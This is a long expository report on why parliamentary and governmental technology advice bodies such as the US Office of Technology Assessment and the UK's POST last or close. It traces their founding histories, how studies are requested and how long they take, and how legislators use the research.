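# Technology advice offices in parliaments and governments: why some last and others close

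## What a technology advice office does, and which ones are compared

A technology advice office is a public body that tells elected politicians what a technology can do, whom it may harm and what choices they have about it. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from 1972 until 1995. The UK Parliament has had the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) since 1989. Presidents and prime ministers tend to rely on their own advisers, such as the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Governments have recently added bodies that deal with a single technology, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested advanced AI models since 2023. Some advice bodies have lasted for decades, others have closed, and a few posts have stood empty for years.

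### Why politicians want advisers of their own

Legislators vote on reactors, vaccines, encryption and weapons, and none of them knows all of these well. Sean Casten, an Illinois congressman, says he trusts his judgment on energy technology but cannot claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population. His statement appears in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a press release for a bill to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

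Harvard's Belfer Center, a policy institute, called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" in 2019, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, which answers research requests from members of Congress. But the people who know most about a technology are generally those who built it, sell it, or run the program that pays for it. An agency proposing a new program wants money, and a company may want a subsidy or may want lawmakers to leave it alone. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees had to rely on testimony from "the very scientists who will spend the money". The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) warns Congress against relying solely on a salesman's summary.

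These people can all be honest and still give a legislator a slanted picture. An engineer who has spent ten years on a reactor design knows better than anyone how it can fail, but has little reason to work out the cost of a rival design or of building no reactor. Without that comparison, a legislator does not know what to ask the engineer. Representative Chuck Mosher, arguing for OTA in 1972, wanted staff who would help members "ask sharper questions, demand more precise answers".

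An adviser on the legislature's own payroll has interests too, above all in next year's budget, and so has a reason to please whoever controls it. The Belfer Center also saw the main problem as the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb, rather than a shortage of information. If so, an office that only produces more good reports will not help much. The Center still wanted a new support body for science and technology, but it asked for short, timely products and more technical staff in members' own offices.

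### What technology assessment is

The classic product of such an office is a technology assessment, a study of the likely good and bad effects of a technology, written to inform a public decision. In the 1972 act that created OTA, Congress similarly defined the office's basic function as providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

The act also lists the steps of an assessment, which a hypothetical bill can illustrate. Suppose a parliament must decide whether farmers may spray pesticide from drones. The assessors start with the likely effects, which are less labor, less exposure for tractor drivers, and perhaps more pesticide drifting onto neighboring land. They trace cause and effect as far as they can, for instance how droplet size and wind speed affect drift. They look for other technologies that could achieve the same goal, such as better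 nozzles on ordinary tractors, and other programs that could, such as support for pest-resistant crops, and compare the effects of each. Then they report their findings to the committee considering the bill and note where nobody has enough data.

Representative Emilio Daddario, who led the push for OTA, gave a fuller account in 1967. He sorted consequences into desirable, undesirable and uncertain, and thought that uncertain ones often called for more research. He wanted assessment to focus mainly on short-term effects that natural science can measure, rather than on changes in values and attitudes, because nobody can predict those well. Assessment, he wrote, is "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment".

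Some thought technology assessment was hopeless. At a 1970 hearing, one academic told Daddario's subcommittee that it was "conceptually impossible", since nobody can untangle a technology's indirect effects even in hindsight, and that markets had guided technology well enough. Others feared it would slow business down and joked that the initials stood for "technology arrestment". The National Academy of Engineering began a 1969 study with a similar worry, but after running feasibility studies with nearly 50 participants, it came to think that assessments could give legislators a better basis for judgment. The academic had a good case about long chains of effects, but the argument is weaker against the drone study, because the parliament will vote either way and will rely on some guess about drift, whether or not anyone has examined it.

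Technology assessment is easily confused with auditing, funding research and running government computer systems. An audit looks back at how an agency spent its money and whether a program did its job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has also done technology assessments since 2002, though a 2018 *Washington Post* editorial doubted that a culture of audits and investigations suits the work. Research funding pays scientists to produce new knowledge, whereas an assessor mostly gathers and weighs what exists. Congress barred OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. A company's chief technology officer often runs engineering, but the United States Chief Technology Officer (US CTO) holds a policy post in OSTP. President Obama created the post in 2009, and AIP's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* explains that it can go to one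 of that office's associate directors. The federal chief information officer oversees spending on government computer systems.

### Advising a legislature and advising a leader

A legislature's advice office serves hundreds of members, many of them political opponents. Its work has to withstand scrutiny from both sides, so the office usually publishes it, and members use it to question the government. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set out options for Congress without recommending any. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party.

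An adviser to a president or prime minister has one client, who can stop listening at any time, even if the law establishes the adviser's post. Much of the advice stays private. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) describes the White House office of that name. The Senate confirms OSTP's director, whose duties Congress set out in a 1976 act. Some presidents have also made the director an assistant to the president, a title that needs no Senate vote and allows for confidential advice. The executive branch has claimed that such close aides need not obey a congressional order to testify, though the only court to address the question directly rejected the claim. A president may also appoint someone other than the director as science adviser.

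Whether one person or a staff gives the advice matters as much as who receives it. A single adviser offers access and quick answers but depends on other people's studies. A staffed office can do its own studies and continue when its director leaves. OSTP falls between the two. It had 58 people in April 2019, but only 23 were political and career staff, whom the office generally pays for itself. Another 23 were on loan from other agencies, and the rest were fellows, unpaid consultants and people on temporary assignment.

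Presidents have also used panels of part-time outside scientists. Because no statute established these panels, they rarely lasted. A new president would often disband the old panel and later form another when he needed advice. The current panel is based on an executive order that President Trump signed, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

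The seven bodies below cover both kinds of client and most of these forms.

| Body | Whom it serves | Year founded | Legal footing | Size | Fate as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | US Congress | 1972 | Act of Congress, still in force | Up to 143 employees, plus contractors | Closed in 1995 |
| POST | Both Houses of the UK Parliament | 1989 | Decision of both Houses; permanent since 2000 | 9 permanent staff and 5–6 fellows (2012) | Open |
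| GAO's technology assessment team | US Congress | 2002; separate team since 2019 | Part of a permanent agency, at Congress's direction | 49 analysts, with a plan for 140 (2019) | Open |
| President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) | US president | 1951, under an earlier name | President's decision | Panel of outside scientists | Ended in 1973 |
| OSTP | US president | 1976 | Act of Congress | 58 people (2019) | Open |
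| US CTO | US president | 2009 | President's decision | One post in OSTP | Occupied, after a long vacancy |
| Government Chief Scientific Adviser | UK prime minister and cabinet | 1964 | Civil service appointment | One post, with the Government Office for Science behind it | Continues |

Of the two legislative offices, OTA was far larger than POST, although the figures should be compared with some caution. The POST figures come from the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, which describes its members as of October 2012. OTA's reported staff rose from 143 in 1991 to 193 in 1992, but the Congressional Research Service suspects that the count had just begun to include contractors. OTA received $21.3 million in its last full year, while POST's direct operating costs were about £500,000 a year, on top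 of the rooms, computing and training that Parliament supplied.

### What counts as a fall

The simplest way for an advice body to end is abolition. President Nixon abolished the White House's Office of Science and Technology in 1973 and split its work between two other agencies.

A legislature can also close an office by ending its funding while leaving the law that created it in place. Congress funds US agencies through yearly acts called appropriations. It ended OTA's appropriation in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 act that created the office. A new appropriation might therefore be enough to restart OTA, although Congress would have to appoint a new board and the board would have to find a director. Casten and four colleagues introduced a bill in October 2026 that would set up a renamed successor, but it specifies no funding, according to Will (2026) in *Another bipartisan push to reboot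 Congress' tech expertise office is underway*.

Posts can go unfilled. PSAC ended this way when Nixon accepted its members' customary resignations and appointed nobody in their place. The post of US CTO was vacant for nearly five years until the Senate confirmed Ethan Klein in December 2025, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Ethan Klein to be fifth US CTO* (2025).

Loss of influence is the hardest kind of decline to detect because no date or document marks it. An office may have staff, money and a full list of publications while the people it serves make decisions without it. There is little evidence of influence even for offices that are doing well. The 2012 table lists POST's impact as difficult to assess and instead cites a 2009 survey in which over 80% of 50 parliamentarians had used its short briefings, called POSTnotes, more than once in the past year. This suggests that members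 read the briefings but doesn't show whether any of them voted differently as a result.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A common vocabulary for this problem comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a Harvard working paper that they followed with a journal article in 2003. They asked why decision makers act on some scientific advice and ignore the rest, and they traced the difference to three qualities:

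- **Salience** is relevance to a choice the user actually faces, at the time the user faces it.
- **Credibility** is the user's belief that the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- **Legitimacy** is the user's belief that the process was unbiased and took account of the values and interests of the different parties.

All three depend on the audience's judgment, so the same study can satisfy a ministry but not farmers. Because users often cannot check the science themselves, they judge its credibility by who took part or by the organization's record of getting things right.

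Each quality has a threshold, and advice that falls below any one of them will probably go unused, however strong it is on the other two. Cash and colleagues do not say where the thresholds lie, and they think the levels vary by issue and over time. They also found that raising one quality often lowers another. In the drone bill example, with the vote eight weeks away, the office could order a year of field trials, which would impress scientists but finish too late. It could let the committee chair, who backs the bill, set the questions and read the drafts. The study would then fit the vote, but the opposition would suspect that the chair had written it. Or the office could seat farmers, beekeepers, drone makers and residents on a panel, which would be fairer but might extend the study to matters the bill does not cover.

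Sometimes the qualities improve together. The farmers on that panel know when the wind drops, so including them may improve both the drift estimate and the fairness of the process. Cash and colleagues report such gains as well as trade-offs, and concede that they have no formula for balancing them. They draw on a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. None of the four case studies covers a parliament's or president's advice office, so the scheme is more useful for suggesting questions about OTA or POST than for predicting whether such offices last.

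### What seven cases can prove

A few cases can disprove a general claim. The claim that a statute keeps an office open, for example, is hard to square with OTA, which had a statute and closed, and POST, which has lasted on a decision of the two Houses. It is much harder to show what caused an office to last or close. OTA and POST differ in size, cost, report length and political system, and any of these might explain why one closed and the other lasted. The two cases are also not independent, since British parliamentarians visited OTA before they set up POST.

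Hindsight is a further problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) applies the three-part test to OTA and concludes that the office earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, because too few members used it. That may well be true, but one can always name a quality that a closed office lacked, and the Federation wants a successor to OTA. Statements made before the closure are better evidence. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of OTA's budget, said that his colleagues' recurring questions had made him doubt the need for the office. OTA stayed open for another sixteen years, so such doubts cannot have been enough on their own to close it.

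## Why legislatures set up their own technology advisers

In the decade before Congress created OTA, its members depended on the executive branch's experts, a handful of them kept asking for a remedy, two public disputes showed the risks of that dependence, and Congress wanted to recover power from the president. For 25 years before POST opened, British members of Parliament (MPs) were similarly dependent, and some kept asking for a remedy. But they had no comparable dispute or push to recover power from the executive, and they had to start their office with private money.

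### From Bartlett's bill to Daddario's

In the early 1960s the executive branch proposed the big technical programs and had far more experts than Congress to judge them. Representative George Miller chaired the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, whose work had grown sharply after President Kennedy promised a Moon landing in 1961. Miller complained in 1963 that members had "to take a great deal on faith". His Republican colleague James Fulton added that the Bureau of the Budget was little help, since it belonged to the executive and made no scientific judgment of the programs. Kunkle (1995) quotes both men in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, a history of OTA's founding written as Republican leaders were planning to close the office.

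Senator Bartlett's August 1963 bill to create a Congressional Office of Science and Technology never reached the Senate floor. Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, had a better platform as chair of a new House subcommittee on science, research and development, which opened hearings that October. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, told the subcommittee that the executive's work had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with it. Although members of both parties agreed with Wiesner about the problem, the subcommittee's staff did not propose a new agency in 1964. They suggested making more use of the National Academy of Sciences and adding technical specialists to committee staffs and to the Legislative Reference Service, which later became the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

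Daddario then tied the idea to a second concern, the damage new technology was doing to the environment. He wanted more science, not less, and thought better-managed technology would cure many of the ills technology had caused. In 1966 his subcommittee introduced the term "technology assessment", and in March 1967 he proposed a board to carry it out. The board would have informed Congress and the executive, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974). All five of its members would have come from the public, according to the legislative history in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*. The bill failed, but Daddario continued to pursue the subject through a seminar, four commissioned studies, and more hearings in 1969 and 1970.

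### The supersonic airliner and the missile shield

During those years Congress also had to decide whether to keep funding the supersonic transport (SST), a planned faster-than-sound airliner. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how the White House handled two reviews of the SST that President Nixon ordered in 1969. A committee of senior officials doubted that the plane could compete with ordinary jets, and the committee's environmental panel expected a very high percentage of the people affected to find the sonic booms intolerable. A panel of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead with the program that September, and the White House tried to keep the unfavorable findings confidential.

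Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote in April 1970 that it would be unfortunate if people thought Garwin's report "highly critical" of the supersonic transport (SST) program. Primack and von Hippel believe he meant to deceive Representative Henry Reuss. The director of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued for the report. On April 13, 1971, a federal appeals court held that the White House science office was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David*. The House had voted on the SST's funding almost a month earlier, and Congress ended the project that year. Just before the House vote, Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who had gone through the contract himself, warned in the Congressional Record (1971) that the public would recover its investment only if the aircraft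 met specific criteria, such as titanium construction. Members could learn these terms by reading the contract carefully, but it would not tell them how loud the engines would be.

Senators had a similar difficulty with antiballistic missiles, which the Pentagon wanted to use to shoot down incoming nuclear weapons. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee, as usual, heard no witness against the plan. The next year a Foreign Relations subcommittee invited former government advisers, who said that even Chinese missiles could easily get through. Senator William Fulbright challenged Defense Secretary Melvin Laird to name independent scientists who disagreed. The subcommittee invited four people from Laird's list. Three came, and none tried to rebut the technical objections. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, also cited an expert committee in support of the system, but committee member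 Sidney Drell denied that it had made the recommendations Foster described. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that Nixon's own scientific advisers had doubts too. Nixon's version of the system, Safeguard, survived its critical Senate vote by 51 to 50, according to *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice*, an article in the journal *Minerva*.

The two disputes can support opposite conclusions about whether Congress needed an office. Without advisers of its own, Congress stopped the SST and came within a vote of rejecting Safeguard, because citizens campaigned and former insiders chose to testify. But that help came late, since the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the SST by the time Congress ended it. It also depended on luck, since a legislature cannot count on a president's former advisers to speak against his successor. The disputes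 cannot have given Congress the idea of an office, because Bartlett's bill came years before them, but they probably won over members whom Bartlett and Daddario had not yet persuaded.

### The act of 1972

By the time the House debated the bill in February 1972, Daddario had left Congress to run for governor of Connecticut. Representatives John Davis, a Georgia Democrat, and Chuck Mosher, an Ohio Republican, argued for it, stressing the executive branch's advantage over Congress. Mosher said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

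Some opponents objected to paying for work that others could do. H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican known for frugality, called the proposal "one more boondoggling board" and wanted the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) to hire the few people needed. The same question had come up at the 1970 hearings, where Lester Jayson, director of the Legislative Reference Service, said that his staff already studied the effects of particular technologies and that a single agency would save on overhead. The Library of Congress' *The Supersonic Transport* (1971) is one such study and supports his point about existing work. The House science subcommittee printed it in a report on technical information for Congress. But Jayson also saw a drawback in relying on his service, which had never had to defend its findings in public, or against interests that wanted to change or suppress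 them.

Mosher answered that GAO examined programs after the fact, when "the water is over the dam", and that CRS had neither the competence nor the inclination for studies that looked ahead. Another member suggested giving the science committee more staff, and Davis replied that technology raised problems for almost every committee. Under the final act, CRS and GAO would supply services to OTA, and their heads would sit on its advisory council. This eased the objection that existing agencies could do OTA's work, but in December 1994 the Senate Republican Policy Committee was again suggesting that CRS could take over many of OTA's duties.

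Members also guarded their own authority. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected when the committee's report described the board as a "policymaking body", and Davis immediately conceded that the wording was poor. Brooks objected to the board's makeup, because the bill let the president appoint four of its eleven members. He thought the president would also control three more, the director and the heads of GAO and CRS, and so outvote Congress's four members seven to four. The House adopted his amendment to limit the board to members of Congress, then passed the bill 256 to 118. Negotiators from the two chambers later gave the parties equal numbers of seats on the board, and Nixon signed the act on October 13, 1972.

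Kunkle concludes that Congress's wish for advice independent of the executive mattered more than fear of technology's harms. His best evidence is the Brooks amendment, because members used it to change the substance of the bill. Earlier drafts also support his conclusion. Public members made up the whole proposed board in 1967, then held seven of 13 seats in a 1970 bill and four of 11 in the 1971 version, and Brooks's amendment removed them altogether.

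The floor speeches are weaker evidence. Kunkle himself shows that the sponsors emphasized giving Congress information because they wanted to calm fears that technology assessment would hold business back. They may have said less about the environment because the subject lost them votes. The vote was also not purely Congress against the president. Democrats, who controlled Congress under a Republican president, backed the bill 180 to 39, while Republicans split 76 to 79, which is much the same pattern that ordinary party rivalry would produce.

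Other historians weigh the motives differently. *Science and Congress*, in The New Atlantis, traces the initial push to skepticism about technology and Congress's eventual decision to act to distrust of the executive. Persons, in *Technology assessment in the United States*, emphasizes Sputnik and environmental and nuclear issues. These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because Kunkle accepts that environmental worry produced the concept of technology assessment and is explaining only why a majority voted for an office.

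*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* opens with the U.S. Congress's reasons for wanting its own technology advisers. Congress found that technology's effects were growing in scale, and that neither its existing agencies nor its procedures could supply timely, independent information about them. It wanted "competent, unbiased information" on physical, biological, economic, social and political effects, to use as one factor in deciding on legislation.

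### POST's private beginning

In Britain the campaign ran through the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, an all-party group that had brought together MPs, peers, scientists and industrialists since 1939. In 1964 the group began to look for a quicker way to get information from scientists to MPs, and for more parliamentary control over science policy. It won some of that control in 1967, when the Commons appointed a Select Committee on Science and Technology with power to summon witnesses. Ledgerwood (2022), a former POST fellow, traced the campaign through official records and members' papers in *'Armed with the necessary background of knowledge'*.

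The Commons lost this committee in 1979, when Margaret Thatcher's new government rearranged the select committees to match government departments, as an earlier parliamentary report had proposed. There was no science department, so a committee on education, science and the arts took over the subject. It held only one major science inquiry in the 1980s. Meanwhile, ministers cut university budgets and withdrew support for research that they thought industry should fund. Ledgerwood argues that the committee's absence fueled the campaign for an advice office. It surely added urgency, though the group had wanted better information for MPs since 1964.

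Sir Ian Lloyd, a Conservative MP, led the campaign for a British version of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In April 1985 he asked Thatcher in the Commons for such an office, and he later went to Washington with colleagues to study OTA. Michael Clark, another Conservative, said in a debate that the trip took place in 1985 (UK Parliament, 2000), but Ledgerwood dates it to March 1986 from the group's papers. That July civil servants warned Thatcher that such an office would acquire "its own political imperatives". John Biffen, who managed the government's business in the Commons, feared that "technical gobbledegook" would overwhelm debates.

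Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, liked the idea but refused to pay for it. By Clark's account she said, "If it is such a good idea, you will find money for it", and wrote a check for £100. Clark told this story many years later, so the wording may be approximate. But it fits the records showing that she encouraged the group to brief MPs on science, and it fits her general view that private funders should decide what was worth supporting.

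The group set up a charity in early 1988. Ledgerwood found that donors had promised it £18,700 a year, including £5,000 each from the chemical company ICI and the oil company Esso, £2,000 from the Royal Society, and £20 from one MP. Clark recalled raising more than £170,000 in two years. The promises would have brought in only £37,400 in that time, so if he was right, most of the money came from one-off gifts or later donors. The group appointed Michael Norton, a former science attaché at the British embassy in Washington, as director, and POST opened in 1989.

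### What each start committed the office to

OTA's sponsors needed a majority of their colleagues in Congress to want to stand up to the White House. In Britain, the prime minister normally leads the majority in the Commons, so the campaigners asked the prime minister for an office that would help them question the government.

Congress authorized up to $5 million for OTA's first two fiscal years, required executive agencies to give it information on request, and let its board subpoena witnesses and documents. In return, OTA had to serve its overseers, who decided which studies went ahead. It also depended on Congress for its yearly appropriation. In January 1974 Mosher warned the advisory council that Congress would "immediately rebel" if the office seemed to make policy. The board approved its first study, on generic drugs, without waiting for the council's advice, and the council's chairman,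 Harold Brown, resigned in 1975. Daddario, by then OTA's director, went along with the board. Kunkle argues that the office therefore became a source of advice on demand instead of the early-warning system Daddario had imagined.

POST began with three or four researchers and fellows working from the Royal Academy of Engineering's offices. It had no statute, no power to demand papers and no promise of public money, which Parliament provided only from 1993. The staff had to show members that the work was useful before asking them to pay for it. They relied on contributions from members of the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee and on fellows with research council funding, so short briefings suited them better than studies on OTA's scale. The founders planned to give half of the board's 20 seats to people from outside Parliament, whom Congress had removed from OTA's board.

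Private funding also carried a risk of donor influence. ICI and Esso had pledged the most, and both had an interest in Parliament's views on chemicals and energy. Ledgerwood reports no interference by donors, but Clark, POST's first treasurer and later its chairman, told the Commons that parliamentary funding gave the office "an enviable degree of independence".

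## How questions reach the office and how long answers take

Under the 1972 act, OTA could take requests from the chair of any committee, from its own board, or from its director after consulting the board. A committee's senior minority member, or a majority of its members, could also ask, but only through the chair. An ordinary member of Congress could not order a study. POST is easier to approach, since any MP, peer or parliamentary team can suggest a topic. Its answers are much shorter and come much sooner than OTA's did.

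### From a chair's request to a printed report

By OTA's own account, its staff talked with the committee before the formal request. Once the request arrived, staff considered whether they had the resources and could provide useful information, and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which made the final decision. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, most requests came from a committee's chair and senior minority member together, which presumably helped with a board split evenly between the parties.

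After approval, a project director assembled a small team and an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. For a study of the drone-spraying bill, the panel might have included a drone manufacturer and a beekeeper. The panel met two or three times, first to suggest approaches and later to criticize drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views, so it did not ask the panel to agree, and it kept responsibility for the conclusions. Contractors analyzed data and wrote case studies, while the team held workshops and visited sites. The staff then wrote a draft, sent it to reviewers inside and outside the office, and revised it. They passed the revised report to the director and the board, and the board had to authorize its release. OTA sent the report to the requesting committee and a summary to every member of Congress, then published the report.

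The best figures on the work behind OTA's reports come from an internal review, OTA (1993). Five staff members examined 18 reports that program managers had picked as examples of good policy analysis. The reports averaged 254 pages, and the shortest had 104. Eleven cost between $300,000 and $600,000, four cost less and three cost more. The average team had four people, including the project director, although many more contributed. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year sat on OTA's panels or attended its workshops.

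A typical report first explained the problem and then set out options for Congress. The reviewers thought the explanations were generally good and the options weaker. About eight of the 18 reports contained little or no analysis of the options, such as what each would cost or whether it would work. Project directors most often told the reviewers that the options came from staff brainstorming or "project director sitting and thinking". Congressional staff disagreed about whether they wanted options at all, but almost all said options without analysis were of no use. Many committees therefore waited about two years for a report that was weakest on the choice they had to make.

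### Month 25

A Congress lasts 24 months. If a committee requests a study in month seven and the study takes 18 months, the short end of what OTA's reviewers considered typical, the report arrives in month 25, after that Congress has ended. By then, bills that did not pass have lapsed, and the committee may have a new chair with other interests. To receive an 18-month study in time, the committee must request it within the first six months, perhaps before it knows which bills it will take up.

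The 18 reports took 26 months on average. At that pace, even a request made on a Congress's first day would produce a report two months into the next one. The reviewers warned that their start dates were unreliable, because OTA kept imprecise records, some projects began long after the request, and a single letter sometimes led to a series of reports over many years. The average may therefore overstate how long the work took, but committees still had to wait, whether the delay came from research or from a shortage of staff.

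Slowness was probably the most frequent criticism of OTA, among supporters as well as detractors, according to an article that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that reports too often came "well after the decisions had been made". Congressional staff made similar complaints to the 1993 reviewers, who thought committees shared the blame for not anticipating their needs. OTA also missed dates it had promised, because it underestimated the work or lacked the staff.

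One reply from OTA's defenders was that a late report could still be useful. The reviewers found several cases in which Congress passed laws that drew on OTA reports up to five years old. This is a fair point about lasting problems such as nuclear waste, but a late report does not help a member who has to vote on a bill next month. In 2006 Representative Rush Holt treated the lasting usefulness of many OTA reports as a sign of how timely they had been, but a report can stay useful for decades and still arrive after the vote that prompted it.

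The other reply was that committees did not have to wait for the full report. OTA also gave testimony and briefings, analyzed bills, held workshops, and issued memoranda and background papers. These reached Congress sooner, and in OTA's early years some critics complained that it produced too many short analyses. But the reviewers, who had reason to defend the office, wrote that interim products "inevitably delay the final assessment" and did not fit well with the panels and outside review. One project spent as much time analyzing bills as it did on its report. A committee that wanted a quick answer might therefore get one with less of the checking that made OTA's work trustworthy, and the full study would be delayed.

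The staff the reviewers interviewed rarely mentioned the quick products, but the reviewers had asked only about full reports, so it is hard to know how well the quick products satisfied Congress. Several staff were frustrated that OTA could not do a smaller assessment that still included options, which suggests that briefings and memoranda did not meet this need.

Two reports in the sample show that OTA could work faster. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six months. *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took about 15 months because one person did all the work, and its director thought a second person would have cut that to under a year. If a committee had requested them in month seven, they would have arrived in months 13 and 22. Both project directors had run several assessments before and already knew something about the subject. OTA could not always count on having such people, since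 about 40% of its research staff held temporary appointments for particular studies.

The reviewers suggested trying shorter assessments, with smaller panels and outside reviewers paid to work quickly. An outside expert at their workshop objected that each quick study would take people away from OTA's real purpose as the one place in the federal government that could "sit and think" about longer-term issues. The objection has some merit, because committees could already get quick answers from the Congressional Research Service. But Congress funded OTA each year, and members who never received a report in time had little reason to value its long-term work.

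### A POSTnote in thirteen weeks

POST has 13 permanent staff, eight of whom concentrate on research, and can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year, according to its head, Bennett (2026), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*. Suggestions from members join a long list with ideas from POST's staff and board. POST asks Parliament's other research teams whether they are already covering a subject, and then ranks the suggestions by four criteria:

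- how much a briefing would help members scrutinize the government, legislate and represent constituents
- whether it would be timely, especially ahead of important developments
- whether POST's approach would add value, for instance because the subject is complex
- whether the parliamentary libraries have published or plan similar research

The staff take the shortlist to the board, which meets about four times a year and includes MPs, peers and experts nominated by the national academies. It has a lighter role than OTA's board, which approved each study and authorized its release. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the head of POST choose the topics, sometimes consulting the board, and decide what goes into a briefing. The board may once have had more control. Cope, in *Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST)*, a set of slides from about 2006, when he was director,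 wrote that a parliamentary board governed all of POST's activities.

POST then publishes a call for contributions, which stays open for six to eight weeks. The writing normally takes another 13 weeks. In the first three, the author, usually a doctoral student, settles the scope and reviews the literature. The review is meant only to give the author a basic understanding of the subject and a list of people to talk to. The author interviews up to 15 academics, companies, campaigners, officials and others between weeks two and five, and finishes a first draft by week eight. Two colleagues from Parliament's research teams check the draft for impartiality and clarity. By week ten it goes to outside reviewers, including the relevant government department or regulator and people with different views of the issue, who have ten working days to respond. In week 13 the head of POST and a professional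 editor make the final checks.

The call and the writing together take about five months. A member who makes a suggestion just after a board meeting may wait up to three months for the next one, so the total can reach about eight months. That is less than half of OTA's typical time and short compared with a UK Parliament, which can last five years. But it is too slow for a member who needs an answer this week, and POST sends most such questions to the House of Commons Library, which answers thousands of confidential inquiries a year. POST also publishes shorter Rapid Responses, and with the Library it is testing a quicker format that staff would write with outside experts.

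Both the timetable and the low cost result from using student authors, whom POST calls fellows. About 30 come each year, roughly one for every major briefing, and a research council or another outside body pays each one to spend 13 weeks in Parliament. Together they add about seven and a half years of full-time work annually, which nearly doubles the capacity of the eight permanent research staff. In about 2006, POST spent around £600,000 a year and published about 20 POSTnotes, so each note cost at most about £30,000, a small fraction of what OTA spent on a full report.

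The arrangement has drawbacks that do not appear in the budget. Each POSTnote has a new author who must learn how to write for Parliament, and a permanent member of staff must supervise them closely, agree on headings and sometimes draft sections. The thirteen-week limit is also why interviews are capped at 15. Because outside bodies choose which students to fund, POST depends on their priorities as well as on Parliament's, although Bennett reports no difficulty with this.

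### The cornflakes test

POSTnotes are short because members have little time. In November 2000, when the Commons debated whether to make POST permanent, Ian Gibson, who chaired its board, said that many members read its papers "over their cornflakes". Nick Palmer, a Labour MP, turned this into "the cornflakes test", meaning that a member should be able to understand a complex issue during a bowl of cereal. According to the UK Parliament record, he admitted that his instinct on receiving a glossy 40-page document was to throw it away, and said that POST's reports were four pages long.

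Paddy Tipping, the minister who replied for the government, doubted that he would pass the test. He sometimes had to read a POST report two or three times. POSTnotes have also grown longer. *Social science research in Parliament* (Kenny, 2018) still described them as four-page briefings, but the current limit is 3,600 words plus a summary of 300 to 600 words, which would be a tight fit on four pages. The summary has to stand alone so that a busy member can read only that.

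Most congressional staff interviewed by OTA's reviewers had time to read only a report's summary and used the rest, if at all, for reference. One former staffer said that the best analysis would go unused "if it is buried in pages of unbroken prose". Yet only seven of the 18 reports had a summary that closely followed the order of the chapters, and about half had no index. A poor index hurt committee staff drafting bills, who had the most use for OTA's extra 250 pages because they needed the detail behind a finding.

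A POSTnote reports what researchers already know and who disagrees. It may include a table of points to consider, but it contains no conclusions or recommendations from POST. A member will find the cost of each way of regulating drone spraying in a POSTnote only if someone else has already worked it out.

### Who uses research in Parliament, and for what

The most detailed evidence about the readers comes from *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017). Starting in 2013, the researchers surveyed or interviewed 157 people, observed Parliament at work and analyzed documents. For case studies, they closely followed one select committee in each House and two bills as committees in both Houses examined them. The first volume presents the findings, and the second contains the methods, interview quotations and full case studies. The study was a joint project of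 University College London, the Economic and Social Research Council and POST. Several of the researchers had worked for POST, including a former director, and one aim was to inform its work.

We can learn little from the survey's main result, that 83 of 85 respondents agreed that research was useful to them. Only 11 of the 650 MPs in the Commons took part, and no peers did. Fifty respondents were parliamentary staff, many of whom handle research for a living. Respondents also understood "research" very broadly, and few people would tell a researcher that research is useless to them.

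When 88 respondents ranked what made them read or use a piece of research, the credibility of its source came first and its relevance second. But Kenny and colleagues could not establish how people judged credibility, and they saw little sign that anyone appraised the evidence. People in Parliament generally did not distinguish between types of research. This fits the view of Cash and his colleagues that users who cannot check the science look at who produced it. It also suggests that an office persuades people largely through its reputation, which helps POST as long as that reputation is good.

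Some interviewees used research to scrutinize a bill or learn the background to a debate. Others wanted support for a view they already held, or a way to score points against an opponent. The case studies also showed that briefings compete with many other sources of evidence. Charities and other nonprofit groups supplied much of the evidence to committees, while universities were underrepresented. Party managers helped choose witnesses for Commons committees on bills, so a witness might be there to serve a party's purposes.

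Grant Hill-Cawthorne, a later head of POST, said the study's findings had helped shape the office's strategy, according to the University of Reading's *Expertise welcome in policy making*. By then POST had set up a Knowledge Exchange Unit to train academics to deal with Parliament and put them in touch with its staff.

### Counting readers and citations

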